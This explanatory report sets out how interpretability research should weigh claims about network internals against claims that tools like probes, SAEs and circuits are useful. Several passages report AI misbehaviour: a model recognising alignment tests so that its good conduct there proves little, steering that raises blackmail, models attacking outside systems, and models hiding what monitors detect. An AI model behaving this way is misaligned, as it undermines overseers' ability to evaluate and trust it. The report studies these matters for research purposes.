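# Separate evidence standards for interpretability findings and for claims that interpretability tools are useful

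## Two kinds of claim in interpretability research

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between the input and the output. Engineers design a training process that adjusts the network's weights, often billions of them, until the network performs well. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, and in almost all cases nobody knows what it is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the field's goals into scientific ones, such as learning how a network solves a whole class of problems, and engineering ones, such as monitoring an AI system for dangerous behaviour or changing how it acts.

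Papers in the field therefore make two kinds of claim. Some describe how a network does something, others claim that a method is useful for something, and a fair number do both in the same abstract. Evidence for one kind of claim is not automatically evidence for the other.

### The basic techniques

Interpretability researchers study *activations*, the numbers a network computes at an internal layer for a given input. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one list of numbers per token at each layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,304 entries. A researcher who feeds in "the capital of France is" and records one layer at the last word gets one such list, and few of its numbers have an obvious meaning by themselves.

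A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to detect a property from activations. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher collects prompts that make harmful requests and prompts that don't, records the activations on each, and fits the classifier to distinguish the two sets. Most probes are linear, meaning they consist of a direction $w$ and a threshold, and flag a prompt with activation $x$ when $w \cdot x$ exceeds the threshold. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, so Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating probes as a source of hypotheses about mechanism and testing those hypotheses by other means.

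A probe can only find what somebody already had a name and a dataset for. Researchers built *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) partly to get round that. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few units, called latents, from a very long list. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAE approximates an activation as

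$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction that belongs to latent $j$ and $z_j$ is how active that latent is. (The full version adds a constant.) Standard training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many latents at once. For Gemma-2-2B they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents, 32 for every number in the activation, and let between 80 and 320 be active at a time. The hope is that networks store many more concepts than they have dimensions, each as a direction, and that the latents will line up with those concepts. Early SAEs did turn up latents that respond to DNA sequences, or to legal terminology. People, or nowadays language models, supply such labels afterwards by looking at the texts on which a latent is most active.

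Other techniques change activations instead of reading them. *Steering* aims to change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha v$. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* highlighted Anthropic's use of steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become good at recognising alignment tests, so its good behaviour in them proved little. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being under evaluation and observed how the model behaved.

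*Ablation* removes a component's contribution to check whether the model can still do a task without it. The crude way is to set the component's activation to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the component's average output. They instead replaced the activation with its average over similar sentences. If a component outputs a name, averaging removes the information about which name it is but keeps the information that it is a name.

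*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run and measures the effect on the output. For example, a researcher might run the model on "the capital of Italy is", store one component's activation, and insert it into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries information about the country. The experiment gives no information about anything the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

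A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. The best-known example also comes from Wang and colleagues. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". They traced this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that move information from one token's position to another's. On their account, the heads together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the full network's behaviour remains, which they call *faithfulness*.

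*Auditing* means investigating a model for hidden goals, knowledge or faults, using whatever techniques work. In one exercise that Google DeepMind cites, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers tried to work out what it was.

### A claim about the network and a claim about the method

Wang and colleagues claim that one group of heads in their GPT-2 small circuit, which they call Name Mover Heads, attends to the name that should come next and copies it to the output. This is a *descriptive claim*, a statement about how a network represents or computes something. Its truth does not depend on what anyone wants to do with the network.

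The claim that a certain probe catches deception better than reading the model's output does is a *tool claim*, a statement that a method helps with a task outside interpretability, such as detection, steering or auditing. Its truth depends on the alternative the method is compared with. For example, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tests probes against a language model that reads the reasoning the suspect model writes before it answers. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes do better in some such comparisons across the literature and worse in others. A tool can also be better because it uses less computation. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) perform roughly as well as medium-sized language models that do the same monitoring, but they need far less computation, provided the activations are already available.

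The Name Mover claim could be correct in every detail and still have no practical use. Anyone who wants to know which name GPT-2 small will print can run the model. Wang and colleagues chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and because people can follow an algorithm that solves it. Those are good reasons for a scientific study, but they don't show whether anyone needs a tool for the task.

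A tool can also be useful when the claim about what it detects is false. A company might have a probe that separates lies from honest answers in the transcripts it wants to screen, and wrongly describe the probe as detecting whether the model believes what it is saying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many existing probes track something that was only correlated with truth in their training data, such as whether the response follows instructions or how probable it is. One of their tests separates truth from obedience by giving the model a sum, such as 7 + 6, and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is false but follows it. A probe for truth should favour the first answer, and a probe for obedience the second. If lies and disobedience occur together in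 the company's transcripts, a probe for disobedience will still catch the lies, but only for as long as the two keep occurring together.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a lie detector is one auditing tool among many, and it can be useful even if it responds to a correlate of lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, it supports confident statements about a model's beliefs, for instance that the model, with at least 95% probability, does not believe it has a certain goal. The weak hope is a claim about a tool's usefulness and can hold without a correct description of what the detector measures, but the strong hope needs that description because it involves making claims about what the model believes. The two kinds of claim are therefore separable in general, but some uses of a tool depend on both, so a reader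 has to check which sort of use a paper proposes.

Neither "descriptive claim" nor "tool claim" is a standard term. The nearest published pair is Google DeepMind's division of research contributions into "understanding" and "methodology", but that sorts whole projects by their main output, and a single paper can make several claims of each kind. This report uses *mixed paper* for one that makes at least one descriptive claim and at least one tool claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) asks authors to state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and uses "descriptive" only for observed patterns. Here the word is broader and covers any claim about the network rather than about what a method is good for. "These heads copy the name" is therefore descriptive, even though it is also causal and mechanistic.

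### Null controls and task baselines

Claims of both kinds need something to compare against. Unfortunately the field uses one word, "baseline", for two comparisons that answer different questions.

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using an analysis that was standard at the time, they found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance. The salmon is a *null control*, a comparison that shows what results an analysis produces when there is nothing to find.

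The usual null control in interpretability is a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with randomised weights and scored how well a written explanation of each latent predicted where it was active. In many settings, the scores were close to those for trained models. A high score is therefore weak evidence by itself that an SAE has found anything the network learned. A null control can also come from within the trained network. Wang and colleagues measured how often a head, when it attends to a name, pushes that name into the model's top five predictions. The Name Mover Heads scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%, so the high score is not common to all heads.

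A *task baseline* is a simpler or standard method applied to the same task, such as prompting the model, fine-tuning it, or having another model read its output. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs help to spot poor-quality data by trying to do the same job without one. This comparison doesn't involve random networks, because it tests whether a simpler method would be enough.

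A null control tests the same method after removing what it should find, while a task baseline tests a different method on the same task. Researchers call both "baselines". Heap and colleagues recommend "randomized baselines", and Korznikov and colleagues use "baselines" for SAEs with some parts frozen at random values, both of which are null controls. Kantamneni and colleagues call for "strong baselines" and mean rival methods. A reader who hears that SAEs "fail to beat baselines" therefore cannot tell whether the latents might be an artefact or whether they are fine and another method does the task better.

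A method can pass either comparison and fail the other. Latents could reflect structure that the network learned, and pass every null control, while an ordinary probe still classifies better. Conversely, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a probe on a language model with entirely random weights that predicts, better than chance, whether a film review is positive. This is possible because random processing preserves some of the information in the text. Such a probe reveals nothing about what training put into the network, but it would still be useful for sorting reviews if it were accurate and cheap enough to run.

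Descriptive claims need null controls, and tool claims need them too, in addition to task baselines. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no null and no estimate of uncertainty, and this seems right. An auditing method that identifies a model's hidden goal should also be tested on a model that has none, to see whether it still reports one.

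### Why the question became pressing in 2025

Researchers had defended sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both as a scientific route to the concepts a network really uses and as tools that would make detection, steering and debugging easier. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2025 that nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the latents against, and that it was unclear whether such concepts exist. They turned instead to practical tasks that could be described "without making any reference to interpretability". SAEs did poorly against simpler methods on several such tasks, in their work and other groups', and the team cut back its SAE research. Researchers immediately disagreed about what the failures showed. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly into understandable parts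 might not have won the team's main test, which was about classifiers that hold up on unfamiliar data. He thought the result was better evidence about where interpretability helps than about whether SAEs describe networks well. A member of the Google DeepMind team answered that SAEs had lost to ordinary probes by a wide margin, which implied that they had failed to find the right concepts. By the end of the year the team had published separate expectations for work that offers a method and work that offers understanding.

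The main question in that exchange is how far a failed tool claim counts against a descriptive one. The field has no agreed answer, and it needs one to settle what evidence each kind of claim requires. Mixed papers are a further problem because a single experiment may bear on both claims and the abstract may not separate them. Readers need a way to tell the claims apart, and reviewers need a way to prevent one from being used to protect the other from criticism. This happens when a method loses to plain prompting and its developers reply that their goal was always understanding, or when a good benchmark score makes an untested story about mechanism seem credible.

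## The case for two standards and the case for one

The dispute over sparse autoencoders (SAEs) continued an older argument. In May 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that most interpretability work in AI safety aimed at basic understanding. He wanted a more even mix of basic and engineering work, partly because engineering applications help show whether the field is making progress. Most people who have written on the question since then agree that the field needs some such signal of progress, but they disagree about whether claims about how a network works need the same kind of evidence as claims that a method is useful.

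No published document sets out two separate standards in full. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, came closest in a short passage headed "What's Your Contribution?", published in December 2025.

### Methodology and understanding

The team asks researchers what their project contributes. A methodology contribution is an insight into how best to solve some type of problem, and the team considers comparison with baselines crucial for it. An understanding contribution is an insight into some phenomenon. It must yield non-trivial predictions that turn out to be correct, and the interpretation must be relevant to safety. Methodology contributions therefore rest on claims that a tool is useful, while understanding contributions rest on descriptive claims.

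One of the team's worked examples shows the difference. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, wanted to know what a language model learns when its developers train it to reason at length. They compared such a model's token-by-token predictions with those of the base model it came from. The predictions mostly matched, and the big differences clustered at the starts of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could backtrack fairly well. They hypothesized that the base model already had the skill but didn't reliably use it at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

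This supports a descriptive claim about reasoning training. Google DeepMind says that for such a claim, it isn't very important to show that this way of comparing two models beats other ways, presumably because nobody is recommending it as a tool. The team adds that the hybrid's score still needs baselines for context. An obvious one would be a null control that backtracks at random moments.

Other opinions in the same document move this two-standard scheme closer to a single standard. The team thinks most contributions that matter for safety are about methodology, because today's models are so far from the future systems it worries about that most facts about them will never be directly useful. What carries over is knowledge of which methods work. The team applies this view to its own research. Two researchers it supervised found SAE latents that are active on names the model knows facts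 about, and steering with those latents made the model invent answers or say that it didn't know. The team now thinks this work taught people less about hallucination than about SAEs, which turned out to be good at discovering things nobody was looking for. If that is right, a paper can look descriptive while most of its value lies in a claim about a tool that was never compared with alternatives. Someone would have to check whether a method that takes less work would have led to the same discovery.

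The team also wants validation that is not "phrased purely in terms of interpretability concepts". One piece of evidence might be that an SAE latent has causal effects and that its most active examples suggest it represents awareness of being evaluated. The team considers it stronger evidence that steering with a vector made from prompts about evaluation makes the model blackmail people more often. Under this rule, a descriptive claim doesn't need to beat a rival method, but it does need a consequence that someone could observe without knowing what a latent is. This seems sensible, because written explanations of latents can score about as well on random networks as on trained ones.

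Finally, the team would judge ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to recover a network's whole procedure, by how much it helps with tasks. This view comes from 2024, when its researchers spent months trying to reduce the error with which SAEs reconstruct activations. Zero error would have been wonderful but was never realistic, and they couldn't say what a lower but non-zero error meant or how low it had to be for SAEs to be useful.

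These opinions are compatible with the two-standard passage only because the team uses "task" very broadly, to include both benchmarks and single predictions that some intervention will have some effect. So a project that aims at understanding can succeed "on a task" just by making a correct prediction. In a talk a day after publication, Nanda explained that objective tasks help researchers find true insights, because it is very easy to fool oneself without them (Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). But a true insight can still be useless, so Nanda said the task should also stand in for a goal that matters. This gives truth and usefulness separate checks, as the two-standard proposal requires. Applying that separation to each claim in a paper, rather than to the project as a whole, goes further than the team did.

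### One test for truth and importance

Sam Marks argued in 2025 that a single demonstration can address two worries about interpretability findings, that they are illusory and that they are unimportant. His example of an illusion is the saliency map, a picture that is supposed to show which parts of an image mattered to a classifier. Such maps seemed informative because they highlighted the silhouette, eye and beak in a photograph of a bird, but they did so equally well for a network with random weights, so they were probably doing little more than detecting edges. To illustrate unimportance, he invented the finding that a rare numerical fault makes GPT-2 represent the phrase "tough luck" with a vector 1.00001 times too long. Even if this were true, nobody could do anything with it.

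Marks's remedy is to use the insight for a task that people cannot do as well without interpretability. The task's goal must not mention interpretability, so "make this model more honest" qualifies and "find the circuit for this behaviour" doesn't. The task can be a toy problem, and Marks asks only for a more lenient form of comparison, in which rival methods work under the same restrictions. He wants more researchers to do this, but not all of them.

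Marks argues against relying on null controls because researchers mostly invent a control after the corresponding illusion has fooled them, and new kinds of claim appear before anyone knows how they go wrong. Trying to use a finding can expose an illusion that nobody has thought of yet, because a false insight should fail when people try to apply it. This is a strong argument against a separate standard for descriptive claims. The best available reply is probably that testing predictions can also expose some illusions nobody has anticipated, since a mistaken account of a network will tend to give wrong predictions about new cases, whatever the source of the mistake.

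The argument is much weaker in the other direction, because a true insight may have no task yet, or none on which the simple methods are bad. In an invented example, a reader gives a descriptive claim a 50% chance of being true. The claim has a 10% chance of producing a method that beats its rivals if it is true, and a 1% chance if it is false. If the method wins, the reader's confidence should rise to 91%. If it loses, confidence should fall only to 48%, because a loss was very likely either way. A loss is stronger evidence when a true claim ought to help. If the chance of winning were 80% for a true claim and 10% for a false one, a loss would cut confidence from 50% to 18%.

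Marks and a member of the Google DeepMind team disagreed about what the SAE failures showed, and in effect their disagreement was about which of these situations they were in. Marks's advice on choosing tasks suggests that many losses are of the uninformative kind. In a follow-up post, *principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, he wrote that standard machine learning is the better approach to any problem that people can readily detect from a model's behaviour, so he would expect an interpretability method to lose on such a problem.

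One of Marks's own results shows how the verdict on a tool can change while the network stays the same. He and his colleagues built a classifier that identifies people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender, although gender and profession were correlated in the labelled data. To do this, they ablated units in the model that seemed related to gender. The method did well against the only reasonable alternative they could think of. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier worked about as well, and he now worries that his method is just an elaborate way of deleting words. He is right to worry about that when judging whether the tool is useful, but whether those units represent gender is a fact about the network and doesn't depend on whether anyone has thought of a simpler method.

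The methods that interpretability tools are compared with also change over time. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading a model's written reasoning is among the simplest ways to monitor it, and it becomes less informative as models write down less of their thinking. A probe that performed worse than this method in 2025 could outperform it a few years later without having improved. One unfavorable comparison is therefore a poor reason to abandon a description, though it is a good reason not to recommend the tool now.

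### Measures that need no application

Four days after the Google DeepMind post made ambitious interpretability a lower priority, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended that goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He agrees that a field without good empirical feedback is in trouble, but denies that the feedback has to come from applications, because he thinks there are strong ways to measure understanding directly.

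One test evaluates explanations of a network's units. A researcher writes down when a unit is active, simulates its activity from that explanation alone, and replaces the real values in the running model with the simulated ones. The model should perform as well as before if the explanation is correct and complete, and worse if it covers only the most striking cases. This is much more demanding than checking whether the explanation fits some examples. Gao wants similarly strict tests for circuits.

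Gao says the strictest measures available give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He sees this as partly good news, because it leaves plenty of room for measurable progress, but he acknowledges that it creates an incentive problem. A team that adopts a stricter measure may do much more work and end up with a circuit that looks no more impressive than published ones, so few people want to write that paper. He thinks the solution is social, and that the field should value rigour much more than it does. Any separate standard for descriptive claims depends on the field valuing rigour. If reviewers are impressed by high scores on weak tests, judging descriptive claims by descriptive evidence encourages researchers to choose weak tests.

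Gao and the Google DeepMind team are partly answering different questions. If simulating a unit's activity from one explanation damages the model less than simulating it from another, that is a reason to prefer the first explanation as a description. It doesn't establish how good an explanation must be before anyone can rely on it to, for example, rule out deception. The team had found reconstruction error so frustrating for the same reason. Gao draws a comparison with AI capabilities, where researchers made very rapid progress on imperfect metrics without a good definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The comparison is limited because a model that solves more programming problems is already useful to programmers, whereas a somewhat more faithful explanation of a neuron may be useless until it is much more faithful.

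The measures may also be unreliable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that conclusions drawn from circuit-level evidence often flip when analysts make different but equally defensible choices. The choice of metric mattered most, yet holding it constant removed less than a fifth of the flips. A good score under one set of choices is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. This doesn't refute Gao, who says himself that none of the criteria is watertight.

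Gao's reasons for wanting full understanding are practical. He compares current methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which gives a sketchy and sometimes misleading picture. Full understanding, in his comparison, is like using a proper debugger. He also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and thinks that people who know why a safety technique works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working. He and Google DeepMind therefore agree on what the research is for, but disagree about whether it has to show practical benefits along the way.

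One commenter on Gao's post objects to the goal itself, arguing that no human could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a correct answer to one question requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere overturns it. If Gao would settle for answers that are merely more robust than those of current methods, the commenter sees little reason to call the programme ambitious instead of pragmatic. Another reader defends Gao by arguing that shallow signals become unreliable when developers optimise a model against them, because this encourages the model to hide whatever the signals detect, and that deeper understanding might be harder to evade. Both points seem plausible, but neither is a reason to judge a description of today's networks by whether it has already produced a tool.

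### Curiosity as a defence

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, goes further than Gao and defends research with no practical purpose in view. In a talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, published as the blog post *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), he describes three aims for the field. The adversarial aim is to catch a model whose output differs from what it internally represents. The empowerment aim, which he considers the most important, is to help people learn from AI systems and keep understanding the world. The scientific aim is to find out what thinking, belief and meaning are, now that people have a second example of intelligence to take apart.

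He defends the scientific aim with a story about glass. Around 1600, glassmakers in Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, which were plainly useful. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope and improved its magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold. He showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, hours before anyone could see them by eye, and the senators doubled his salary. Galileo then turned the telescope from ships to the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter.

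The story is about which questions to ask, and Bau doesn't propose a test for the answers. It also fits Marks's argument better than Bau may have intended. Before Galileo reported anything about Jupiter, his telescope had beaten the naked eye at a task the senators cared about, and anyone who doubted it could wait for the ships to arrive. That gave people some reason to trust it where they couldn't check. The story is also about a success. Many people must have followed their curiosity with good instruments and found nothing, but we don't hear about them. One reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he hoped to find evidence on whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bau agreed, wrote that some questions are more important than others, and edited the post.

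A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued, similarly, that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, especially before they had developed them, and that a rule that research must prove useful within ten years would have steered them elsewhere. The Google DeepMind team concedes that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs, and it wants some of the field to do it. It says its members disagree about how much there should be, but it expects researchers to do too much because they enjoy it.

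The team also describes a way of working that makes the dispute much less sharp. Lindsey's group at Anthropic often starts with a vague question and looks for an objective task only at the end. One project he supervised began with "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to that character. Only then could they test whether keeping activations high along this direction makes the model harder to manipulate without making it less capable. If they had insisted on a task at the outset, the project might have gone nowhere. Researchers can therefore choose a topic out of curiosity and still use a test to decide what to believe about it.

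In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford responds to sceptics who consider neural networks too complex to understand. He points out that people designed and built these networks, and that biologists attempt to understand harder systems. He also gives examples to answer the charge that analysis never improves anything. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for interpreting image classifiers to find a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, helped other researchers design better models of a different type.

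These cases show that descriptions can lead to useful results. They help less with judging a description that hasn't yet done so, because Potts picked them knowing how they turned out. His definition of interpretability also includes free-form analysis by people who wouldn't call themselves interpretability researchers. Nearly every improvement in AI then depends partly on interpretability, which makes the claim easier to defend but less informative about circuits or SAEs in particular.

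In August 2025 Potts conceded that he had no success story for interpretability in AI safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed them by changing its training and its instructions. As far as the public knew, circuit analysis played no part. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on massive adversarial testing of behaviour in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. This was a fair assessment of the tools of the time, but it is now out of date. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed within months, and Lindsey describes interpretability as part of Anthropic's investigations into real incidents in which its models attacked outside systems. Potts's concession did not count against the descriptive findings he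 admires, and he asked for both deeper theory and more concrete improvements to models.

### Positions in between

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want the field to make usefulness a core criterion without demanding it of every paper. They call work actionable if its insights inform actions towards goals outside interpretability. They judge how actionable a paper is by how precisely it states what someone should do, from "could inform safety research" up to full instructions, and by how well it shows that doing so helps. The GPT-2 small circuit that Wang and colleagues found ranks near the bottom on both scales, but Orgad and colleagues still call such exploratory work imperative because later researchers built on it. In reply to Bau, they say that they don't disagree with him, and that the field will have more impact if it tracks actionability.

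They are strict about claims that tools are useful. They accuse the field of "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with one another, and they want those methods compared with prompting and fine-tuning. They also share some of Marks's reasoning, since they say that real applications are evidence that a finding is not an artefact of the analysis.

Orgad and colleagues organize their criteria less clearly than their argument. For work that changes a model's output, they list comparison with standard baselines alongside mechanistic faithfulness (whether intervening on the identified components has the predicted effects) and treat both as ways of evaluating actionability. But a paper can do well on either one and badly on the other, and a reviewer who combines the two into one verdict loses that information. The criteria seem right, but they would work better if each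 were attached to the kind of claim it tests.

Isabelle Lee, one of Orgad's co-authors, also offers a more exact standard for descriptions. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might be responding to the profession, which would mean the model is biased, or to the text saying that the person is male, which would not be evidence of bias. Both readings fit all the data and would fit any repetition on similar data. Only new cases, such as a sentence about a female doctor, can distinguish them, because there the two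 readings lead to different predictions.

This demand applies to descriptive claims and requires no comparison with a rival tool, so it belongs with the two-standard view. But the motive is practical, because Lee and colleagues want developers to use interpretability to evaluate models, and nobody should act on the first reading until the second has been ruled out. They rate SAEs, probes, attention maps and a type of model with built-in human concepts against their three demands, and conclude that no family currently meets all of them. The ratings are rough (several are "maybe"), and rating whole families is a little odd, since whether a claim is falsifiable depends more on the researcher's care than on the method.

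Lindsey reports that by December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, whose main aim had long been to understand networks fully, had shifted substantially towards work that it expects to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey also writes that the team's investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator who looks into one incident usually has no set of similar incidents with known answers on which to test a method. The conclusion is a descriptive claim that people will act on, so it needs the sort of evidence that Lee and colleagues ask for, and a separate descriptive standard becomes more necessary as practical work of this kind increases.

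Most of the arguments for a single standard are about which research deserves people's time, and the pragmatists may well be right about that. A research programme can be a poor use of time even if every description it produces is correct. Marks's point about unforeseen illusions is an exception, because it concerns whether a description is true. It is a reason to treat a successful application as valuable evidence for a description, but not to require one.

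| Position | Test for descriptive claims | Test for tool claims | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Non-trivial predictions that come true, stated in terms outsiders can check | Comparison with baselines on a task that matters for safety | Researchers easily fool themselves, and true insights can be useless |
| Marks | Preferably the same test as for tools | Beating methods that don't use interpretability, in a fair comparison | Use exposes illusory and unimportant insights |
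| Gao | Strict measures of explanations and circuits | None proposed | Understanding has its own feedback, and should outlast current models |
| Bau | None proposed | None proposed | Nobody can foresee what curiosity will find |
| Potts | No specific test; wants deeper theory | Concrete improvements to models | Good theories pay off eventually, but sceptics need to see results |
| Orgad and colleagues | Predicted effects of interventions; practical use welcome but not required of every paper | Comparison with prompting, fine-tuning and other standard methods | The field rewards novelty and neglects practical value |
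| Lee and colleagues | Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive | None separate from the descriptive test | People can't safely act on an explanation while a rival fits equally well |

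## Causal tests of how a network computes something

The claim that certain attention heads copy a name to the output is a causal claim. If it is right, changing what those heads do should change the output. *Causal validation* means testing a descriptive claim by changing part of the network and checking that behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true. The researcher states the claim, chooses the components, intervenes on them, measures the effect, and compares it with a null control. The choices made at each step can decide the result.

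### The test step by step

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They claimed that a small set of neurons controls this preference. These neurons are the individual units of the MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers and process each token separately. The claim is specific enough that it could be disproved, because it covers one behaviour, one kind of component and a few kinds of sentence.

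Arora and colleagues found circuits made of neurons that were about as small as circuits made of SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had used the output of each MLP layer, after the layer mixes its neurons together. Taking the activations one step earlier made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's influence removed most of the remaining difference. Researchers had widely assumed that circuits made of neurons would be too large to be useful, which was one reason for training SAEs.

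To find a circuit, the researchers scored neurons on 300 pairs of inputs such as "The parents" and "The parent", and kept the neurons with the highest scores. They tested the result on 40 other pairs. The intervention was to replace the activation of every unit outside the circuit with its average over a dataset. The measurement was the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right verb form minus its raw score for the wrong one. They then calculated faithfulness as

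$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{circuit score} - \text{fully ablated score}}{\text{full model score} - \text{fully ablated score}}.$$

The fully ablated score is the network's score when the researchers ablate every candidate component. They subtract it because the rest of the network may still favour the right answer somewhat, and the circuit shouldn't get credit for that. A circuit that reproduces the whole behaviour has a faithfulness of 1, and about 200 neurons were enough to get close to that.

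Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the fully ablated network scores 0.5 and the circuit scores 3.05. Faithfulness is then (3.05 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.85. If a random circuit of the same size gets 0.80, the researcher's selection of components explains very little, because almost any selection of that size would score about as well, perhaps because the circuit includes most of the network.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of null control on circuits made of edges, which are connections between components. They compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit scored higher than all 100 of its random sets. This is good evidence that the circuits are not arbitrary, but a ranking doesn't show the size of the gap. If all the random circuits in the invented example scored between 0.78 and 0.82,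 the researcher's circuit would come first by a margin that hardly matters. A paper should therefore report the random circuits' scores.

### Keeping the circuit and removing it

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers should also ablate only the circuit, to test whether the behaviour depends on it. Arora and colleagues put the score from this second test into the same formula in place of the circuit score, and call the result completeness. It should be close to 0. If the network in the invented example scores 0.8 without the circuit, completeness is 0.10, and most of the network's performance depended on the circuit. If it scores 2.9, completeness is 0.80, and the network has another way of doing the task.

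GPT-2 small has more than one way of doing the name task. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in 2022 scored 3.10 by itself, compared with 3.56 for the full model, so they reported that it achieved 87% of the model's performance. (This ratio equals the formula above only if the fully ablated score is zero.) When they ablated all the Name Mover Heads, which copy the right name to the output, the score fell by only 5% because other heads that normally did little of this copying took over. Wang and colleagues called these Backup Name Mover Heads and guessed that they exist because parts of the network were switched off at random during training, which favors networks with spare parts. A researcher who had tried only this ablation might have concluded that the Name Mover Heads were unimportant.

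The backup heads show why an explanation can be highly faithful but incomplete. Wang and colleagues imagine a network that contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. Keeping only one preserves the behaviour perfectly, but an explanation that mentions only that one leaves out half the mechanism. They therefore required the circuit and the full model to stay similar when the same components are removed from both. There were too many combinations of components to test them all, so they sampled. Removing random combinations or whole classes of heads gave small differences. But when they searched for the most damaging combination, adding one head at a time, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score. They reported that their circuit failed this test, which was their strictest.

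They also built a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. It was about as faithful as the full one. Tests with random combinations showed that it was less complete, although both circuits did about equally badly under the deliberate search. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses a check that needs less computation: remove the whole circuit once and measure how much performance changes. That is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't locate the missing parts.

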